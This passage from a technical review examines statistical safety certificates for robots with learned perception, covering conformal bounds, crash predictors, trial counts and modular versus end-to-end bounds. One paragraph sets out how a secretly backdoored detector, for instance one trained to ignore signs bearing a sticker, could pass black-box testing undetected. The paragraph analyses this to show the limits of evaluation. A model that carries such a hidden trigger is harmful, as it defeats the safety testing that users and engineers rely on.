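This test also combines probabilities incorrectly. The software computes a 90% bound for each of the five quadcopters and uses the largest, so that safety "holds simultaneously for all agents". Each quadcopter may exceed that bound in 10% of runs, and if those runs don't overlap, all five stay within it in only 50% of runs. A joint 90% guarantee needs a 98% bound for each quadcopter, or a score equal to the largest error among the five.

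The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues extends the method to barrier functions with an imperfect model of the dynamics. In a maze with 17 obstacles, every run was safe with all three calibration approaches. Against a 90% target, the error stayed within the margin in 66.8% of runs after a single calibration, 87.2% with simple recalibration, and 99.8% with the robust method.

Neither paper addresses perception errors. The method could cover a position estimate whose error changes gradually with the robot's path. It could not cover a missed sign, because a small change in path can make the robot miss a sign it would otherwise detect, and no useful β bounds such an abrupt change.

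An allowance can also cover a deployment shift of known size. If no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between testing and deployment, a bound calibrated to fail in 2% of runs fails in at most 5% in deployment. Calibrating to 2% instead of 5% raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to 49. *When Environments Shift* builds a planner on robust conformal bounds of this general kind. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that such methods require engineers to know exactly which shifts are possible.

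Against an attacker, the same technique protects only against changes of limited size, such as moving the sign by up to 20 centimetres. Even then, it guarantees only that most ordinary cases withstand every such change, so an attacker who can also choose the building may choose one where some such change succeeds.

### Failure predictors with a fallback

Another option is to let the robot run and stop it when a failure seems likely. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, trained a neural network to predict from a drone's last four depth images whether the drone would crash. If the network predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands.

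The guarantee comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which applies to a predictor drawn at random from a trained distribution. With high probability over the N training environments, its expected error rate is at most the average training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the trained distribution and one chosen in advance, and shrinks roughly as 1/√N. As in whole-run calibration, each environment counts as one case. The paper used 10,000 environments for the bound:

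| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate without the predictor, in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Guaranteed limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions on the real drone | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

The union bound turns this limit into a limit on the probability of a crash. The drone crashes only if the predictor misses the danger or the emergency stop fails. With random obstacles, the risk is at most 12.8% plus the probability that the stop fails, provided that alarms come about half a second ahead, the time the drone needs to stop. On the real drone, all three wrong predictions were false alarms, and the predictor raised an alarm in all 11 runs that would have ended in a crash.

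When failures are rare, a predictor can have a low overall error rate and still miss every failure. In one of Farid and colleagues' examples, failures occur in 12.5% of cases, and the predictor with the fewest errors never raises an alarm. They therefore also place separate bounds on the share of failures missed and the share of successes interrupted. They acknowledge that it is still difficult to obtain useful bounds for a controller with a 99.9% success rate. With 10,000 environments and 99% confidence, the penalty in the bound is at least 2.2 percentage points, far more than the 0.1% of runs that fail without any predictor.

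The predictor does not influence the controller before an alarm, so adding it causes no closed-loop shift. But a new controller or a new kind of environment needs a new bound. The later *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) has the same difficulty, because the guarantee for its conformal prediction alarms holds only if a new run comes from the normal closed-loop distribution. A threshold calibrated on normal runs limits false alarms but not the number of failures the monitor misses once conditions change.

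*SAFECAST* (2026) addresses deployment shift in robots whose neural network turns images and spoken or written instructions into actions. Its monitor predicts failure from the network's internal activity. To make alarms more reliable in new conditions, it adds contrast sets, which are groups of deliberately varied examples, to training and calibration. This can help with variations the engineers thought of, but the guarantee from conformal calibration does not cover other variations.

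The methods cover different shifts:

| Method | Closed-loop shift | Deployment shift | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case score over all states | Yes, for any route | No | Only if the attacker can do no more than influence the route |
| Error rate for each state | Yes, if the state includes everything that affects perception | Only while the rates stay within their intervals | No |
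| Conformal bound with an allowance for change | Yes, up to the assumed sensitivity | Up to the assumed size | Only changes of limited size |
| Failure predictor with a fallback | No, if the controller changes | No guarantee, though alarms may help | No |

### Conditions that tests rarely include

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a test can be when engineers fail to anticipate a condition such as snow or a new sign design. The evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. The model may behave differently in a hidden context that makes up a share p of test inputs and a larger share s of deployment inputs (ε and δ in the paper). Outside this context, a safe and an unsafe model give identical outputs.

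If none of m random tests falls in the hidden context, the evaluator cannot tell the two models apart. This happens with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. In deployment, however, their risks differ by at least sL, where L is the difference in average loss between the hidden context and all others. Srivastava proves that, for any way of estimating the deployment risk, the expected error for at least one of the two models is at least

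(sL/4) · (1 − p)ᵐ.

Suppose the robot's detector normally misses 15% of signs but misses all of them on glossy floors, so L = 0.85. Glossy floors appear in one test image in 1,000 and in half of the buildings where customers use the robot. After 100 random tests, the bound is 0.096, so the estimated miss rate can be off by almost ten percentage points on average. It takes 2,996 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one glossy floor. One image of a glossy floor might reveal the weakness, but it wouldn't show how common these floors are in customers' buildings.

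This result applies to perception modules even if we don't assume that a model behaves well only during tests. For instance, testing TaxiNet on bright images, however many, would not have revealed how much worse it does in the dark. Srivastava gives the example of a car that engineers tested mostly without snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

The bound is much weaker if engineers choose their tests instead of drawing them at random. It becomes (pL/4)(1 − mp), or about 0.0002 in the glossy-floor example. The proof places the unknown context at random among all inputs, so on average it is no more common in deployment than in tests. But real perception failures usually have physical causes, and an engineer who suspects glossy floors can test on them directly.

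The error rate in deployment can again be much higher than the measured rate if someone in deployment has secret information. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava constructs a model that fails on every deployment input, although no efficient evaluator without the secret can distinguish it from a safe one. For the robot, the closest case is a detector that someone has secretly trained to ignore any sign with a particular sticker. Srivastava stresses that these are worst-case models and that typical trained models need not behave this way.

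Looking inside the model can help, but estimating the deployment risk still takes data from deployment. Suppose a probe of the network's internal activity is right 90% of the time when the hidden context is present and 90% of the time when it is absent. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 deployment samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If engineers can check where the sign really was, they can get the same accuracy from 738 independent readings without a probe.

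### Testing γ in deployment

To show that a measured γ holds in deployment, engineers need to take a random sample of real journeys with the final controller and compare perception's output on each journey with an independent record of the truth, such as surveyed sign positions. If γ is supposed to be at most 0.05, 59 journeys are enough to show this with 95% confidence if none has an invalid measurement function, and 93 are enough if at most one does. The journeys have to be independent, so 59 journeys through one building are not enough if the errors depend on the building.

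Passing such a test requires a detector whose γ is well below the limit. A robot with a true γ of 0.039 would complete 59 journeys without an invalid one only about one time in ten. Counting accidents would be easier, but it would not show whether the error margin holds. In the maze experiment, a third of runs exceeded the margin after a single calibration, yet every run was safe.

A test at the start cannot rule out later changes, so engineers also need a check that continues during use. They can keep a score that starts at 1, multiply it by 4 after each journey with an invalid measurement function, and multiply it by 0.84 after every other journey. If the chance of an invalid function is at most 5% on each journey, whatever happened before, the expected score never rises. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however long the robot operates.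 If γ jumps to 0.21, as in the closed-loop example, a score that is 1 at the time of the jump typically reaches 20 after about 20 more journeys.

Neither check protects against an attacker, who can wait until the test is over and needs to cause a failure on only one journey. Engineers have to limit what an attacker can change, and then show that perception works under every change that is still possible.

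## How much safety the combined bounds certify

Even if measured error rates hold in deployment, a combined bound is useful only if the risk it allows is low enough for the application. Tests of three certified systems show how close their bounds are to the observed failure rates, and how much testing can confirm about those bounds.

### Certified and observed rates

The table covers CORE by Ravichandran and colleagues, Perceive with Confidence by Dixit and colleagues, and the belief-based shield from *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* at its strictest threshold, β = 0.95. The last column is the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate. For CORE, the table counts only tasks in which the planner steered towards a hazard. For the shield, a run counts as safe if it did not fail, even if it got stuck.

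| System and test | Certified safe | Observed safe | Trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, simulation | 90% | 93.3% | 30 | 77.9–99.2% |
| CORE, hardware | 90% | 86.7% | 15 | 59.5–98.3% |
| Perceive with Confidence, simulation | 85% | 100% | 100 | 96.4–100% |
| Perceive with Confidence, hardware | 85% | 90% | 30 | 73.5–97.9% |
| Shield, TaxiNet, random error rates | 36% | 66% | 200 | 59.0–72.5% |
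| Shield, TaxiNet, adversarial error rates | 36% | 73% | 200 | 66.3–79.0% |
| Shield, Obstacle, random error rates | 28% | 94.5% | 200 | 90.4–97.2% |
| Shield, Obstacle, adversarial error rates | 28% | 92.5% | 200 | 87.9–95.7% |

A test confirms the certified level only if the whole interval lies above it. Perceive with Confidence in simulation and all four shield tests meet this condition. The other three tests are too small to confirm or refute their certified levels. For example, CORE's 28 successes in 30 simulated runs are compatible with both the certified 90% and a true rate of 78%. If the true rate were 85%, about 15% of such experiments would still produce at least 28 successes.

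With two failures, it takes 61 runs to show with 95% confidence that the true success rate is at least 90%. If CORE kept failing at the observed rate of one run in 15, it would take about 240 runs. Even the interval of 77.9–99.2% may be too narrow, because the 30 runs covered only six tasks, with five runs each. Five runs past the same wet-floor sign provide less evidence about new hazards than one run past each of five different signs.

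A system can also meet a target because the test is easy. In Dixit and colleagues' simulation, the averaged baseline avoided collisions in 86 of 100 rooms, just above the 85% target, despite misdetections in 54 of them. When they placed a single chair on the direct route to the goal in each of 100 new rooms, neither the baseline nor the uncalibrated detector reached 85%.

The shield's certificates hold in the tests but are far below the observed rates of avoiding failure. The bound multiplies a worst-case probability of 0.95 per step over 20 or 25 steps, so small underestimates at each step compound. On TaxiNet with random error rates, 66% of runs avoided failure, which corresponds to about 97.9% per step over 20 steps. The certified level also poorly predicts which setting is safer. Raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 increased it from 12% to 36%, while the observed rate fell from 74.5% to 66%,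 a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the runs that did not fail got stuck. At β = 0.95, only 39.5% of the random TaxiNet runs and 14% of the random Obstacle runs finished safely.

### The largest term sets the total

Since the union bound adds the risks, the total cannot be lower than its largest term. If γ is 0.25, a controller with η = 0.05 gives a total of 0.30, and a perfect controller still gives 0.25. Likewise, the bound of 0.25 for CORE's robust alternative would not improve with a slower robot or a better barrier function.

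The certificates differ in which term is largest:

| Certificate | Control risk η | Measurement risk γ | Calibration risk α | Total δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE, as published | 0.10 | 0 | not counted | 0.10 |
| CORE, robust alternative | about 0 | 0.25 | not counted | 0.25 |
| Perceive with Confidence | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Shield on TaxiNet, β = 0.95 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

For Perceive with Confidence, almost all the risk is measurement risk, so engineers can lower the bound only by inflating the boxes more, improving the detector or calibrating on more rooms. For the shield, unlimited calibration data would remove only the 0.05 and leave a bound of 0.64. To lower it further, engineers would have to raise β or shorten the run, but the agent gets stuck more often when β is higher.

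### The data cost of a small measurement risk

Suppose that a measurement function is invalid with probability p on each journey, and engineers observe n independent journeys without an invalid one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. (A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval keeps half of the 5% for its lower end, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.) The number of trials therefore grows in inverse proportion to the risk:

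| Risk to certify | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion |

The last two rows are the levels that matter for cars. Badithela (2024), in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, notes that engineers often expect success probabilities of 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁹ in such applications. At ten minutes per journey, 3 million journeys would take one robot 57 years. To be likely to pass, the system must also be much safer than the limit being tested. A detector whose true risk is half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no failures. For a 90% chance, its risk has to be about 1/28 of the limit.

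Dividing the system into modules does not reduce these numbers. If engineers split a total risk of one in a million equally between η and γ, they need 6 million failure-free trials for γ alone. The modular approach saves work only if a perception trial takes less work than a test of the whole system, for example because engineers can use recorded or simulated images.

These figures also leave a calibration risk of 5%. Suppose engineers want a single bound that includes this risk, and their rule is to certify a risk of ε after n clean trials. The union bound then gives ε + (1 − ε)ⁿ. Its minimum over ε is about (1 + ln n)/n, so a combined bound of one in a million requires nearly 18 million clean trials.

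### From a system target to a requirement on the detector

The calculation so far derives a bound for the system from measured error rates. Safety engineers usually start instead with an acceptable risk for the system and work out how good each part has to be. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in images from a forward-facing camera.

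The pilots are still the main safeguard, so the loss or malfunction of the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which shows how component failures combine to cause a system failure, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. The assessment halves this figure, assuming a four-hour flight with an average of two signs. The detector's probability of missing a sign must therefore be at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

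The aircraft's speed and stopping distance limit how many images the detector gets. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so reacting and stopping take about 66 metres. Since detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign, this leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The design uses 12 images in this window and confirms a sign if the network finds it in any six or more of them.

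The system misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more images. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability p, this has probability

Σᵢ₌₇¹² C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result equals the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at p ≈ 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p ≤ 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The requirement is sensitive to p, since a network that misses 20% of images would miss about 0.4% of signs, 20 times the target. Confirming a sign after only five detections would allow a miss rate of about 17%, but it would also cause more false alarms.

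A network that is right on only 90% of images seems to be enough for a system that misses one sign in 20,000, provided the images are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, since they come from one approach to one sign, but replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, correlated data.

This answer works only if the verification includes the target for whole approaches, because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still far exceed the target miss rate. If it misses 10% of signs in every image and no others, its per-image miss rate is exactly 0.1, but the system misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target. In the worst case, the network misses seven images on some approaches and none on the others, and the system misses 17% of signs. To guarantee the target under any form of dependence between images, the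 per-image miss rate would have to be at most 7 × 0.0002/12, or about 0.00012, which is more than 800 times stricter. Even if only one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network never detects it, these signs alone put the system's miss rate at five times the target, while adding only a tenth of a percentage point to the per-image miss rate.

Pai also calculates how much test data the network needs. The tolerance is 0.012, half the gap between the requirement of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124, and the estimate may be off by more than this with probability at most 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded errors, then requires

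n ≥ ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²),

or 26,393 independent images. A direct test of the target would take about 34,500 independent approaches without a missed sign at 99.9% confidence, or 15,000 at 95%. Each approach costs more than a single image, but the direct test needs no assumption about how misses within one approach are related.

### The objection that accuracy is the wrong measure

Pai's requirement treats all misses alike and doesn't cover false alarms, which Pai leaves to future work. Badithela argues that engineers should judge perception by its effect on the whole system. In the main example, a car approaching a crosswalk must stop just before it if a pedestrian is waiting and must not stop there otherwise. Badithela uses a confusion matrix and a Markov chain to calculate the probability that the car meets its requirements, as in the TaxiNet analysis.

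Maximising recall for pedestrians, the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, does not necessarily make the system safer. Engineers often try to do this, but a detector tuned this way usually has lower precision, meaning that more of its pedestrian reports are false. In Badithela's model, a detector with 90% recall and 90% precision reports a pedestrian in 5% of readings of an empty crosswalk. With 99% recall and 70% precision, the figure is 21%. The second detector makes the car more likely to stop for a real pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when the crosswalk is empty.

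This conclusion depends on counting an unnecessary stop as a safety violation. For a delivery robot in an empty corridor, such a stop is only a nuisance, and higher recall probably does make the robot safer. For a car with traffic close behind, a false alarm can cause a collision, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recognise in their treatment of ghosts. A single accuracy figure cannot reflect this difference.

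Badithela also shows that the measured accuracy depends on what counts as an error. The test used 6,019 laser scans from nuScenes, a public set of driving data, and a standard detector called PointPillars. Within 10 metres of the car, the same detector gets three different scores:

| What counts as correct | Score for pedestrians within 10 metres |
|---|---|
| Each pedestrian labelled correctly | 64% |
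| The right report for a whole distance band with only pedestrians in it | 72% |
| The right report for each car-width segment of the band with only pedestrians in it | 65% |

The first measure is too strict for a planner that stops the same way for one pedestrian as for five. The second is too lenient, because detecting a pedestrian beside the car can hide a missed one in front of it. The third matches the areas that the planner considers separately. In the crosswalk example with a pedestrian present, the probability that the car meets its requirements was highest under the second measure, lower under the third, and lowest under the first. All three probabilities were far below the levels expected of self-driving cars. Badithela attributes this partly to using only one type of sensor and to not tracking objects from one scan to the next.

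Like Pai, Badithela derives requirements for the detector from a system target, but does so for one particular controller. If a pedestrian is present, the car meets its requirement with probability at least 1.58·TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians the detector labels correctly, provided that TP is at least 0.6. The system target is 0.99(1 − 0.1d), where d is the distance to the crosswalk. Combining the two gives

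TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The detector therefore has to find about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit and 71% at 5 units. The linear formula caps the guarantee this method can certify at 0.958, even for a perfect detector (TP = 1).

A modular bound can partly answer the objection. γ is the probability that the assumption used in the safety proof is wrong, so it doesn't have to measure accuracy. Dixit and colleagues, for example, require only that the enlarged boxes contain every visible chair, not that the boxes are the correct size. But γ still counts errors that would not have affected this controller, and the objection still applies to those errors.

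### Modular and end-to-end bounds

Counting harmless errors lets engineers reuse the bound with another controller. Dixit and colleagues' guarantee, for example, covers every planner that stays in known free space, whereas engineers must recalculate Badithela's formula for each controller.

Engineers can instead obtain an end-to-end bound by running the complete system many times and counting failures. For a single controller, this can give a much stronger result. Dixit and colleagues ran 100 simulations without a collision, which bounds that planner's collision risk at 4.5% with 99% confidence. Their modular bound, from 400 rooms, is 15% at the same confidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because they chose 15% in advance. If they had inflated the boxes by the largest of the 400 scores, the same rooms would have supported a bound of 1.1%, but the larger boxes would have blocked more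 routes.

For a fixed inflation and the same test rooms, the end-to-end bound can never be worse, because a safe planner collides only after a misdetection, so there cannot be more collisions than misdetections. Its advantage depends on the share of misdetections that lead to a collision, which varies with the planner. For the averaged baseline, that share was at most 14 in 54 (26%) with one planner setting and 2 in 64 (3%) with the other. On the real robot, it was 15 in 30 (50%). An engineer who measured 3% with one planner and used it to scale down γ for another could underestimate the risk by a large factor.

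Dixit and colleagues also object that some existing end-to-end methods require engineers to train the whole system together and to start from a good prior (an initial guess at suitable policies). The objection applies to guarantees obtained during training, such as PAC-Bayes bounds for learned controllers, but not to testing a finished system, which requires neither.

To find out which approach is better in practice, engineers would need both bounds for the same robot, at the same confidence level and from the same random sample of environments. They would calibrate perception on one part of the sample, then run several controllers on the rest with the same perception module. For each run, they would record whether the measurement function was valid and whether the robot failed. The tests in the table at the start of this section do not include such a comparison.

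The modular approach would be the better choice if its bound met the safety target for all the controllers and the robot could still do its job with the necessary margins. If only the end-to-end bounds met the target, engineers would have to test each controller separately, which is harder on real hardware than in simulation. If they split 3,000 hardware runs evenly among ten controllers, each gets 300 runs, which limits its risk to 1% if none of them fails. If the measurement function is instead checked in all 3,000 runs and is never invalid, γ is 0.1% for all ten controllers, as long as the check covers every state that any of them could reach. In simulation, engineers can run all ten controllers in the same 3,000 environments. If there are no failures, a union bound over the ten tests limits every controller's risk to 0.18% with 95% confidence, provided that nobody tuned the controllers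 on those environments. Being able to reuse γ therefore helps most when engineers change the controller often and have to test it on real hardware.
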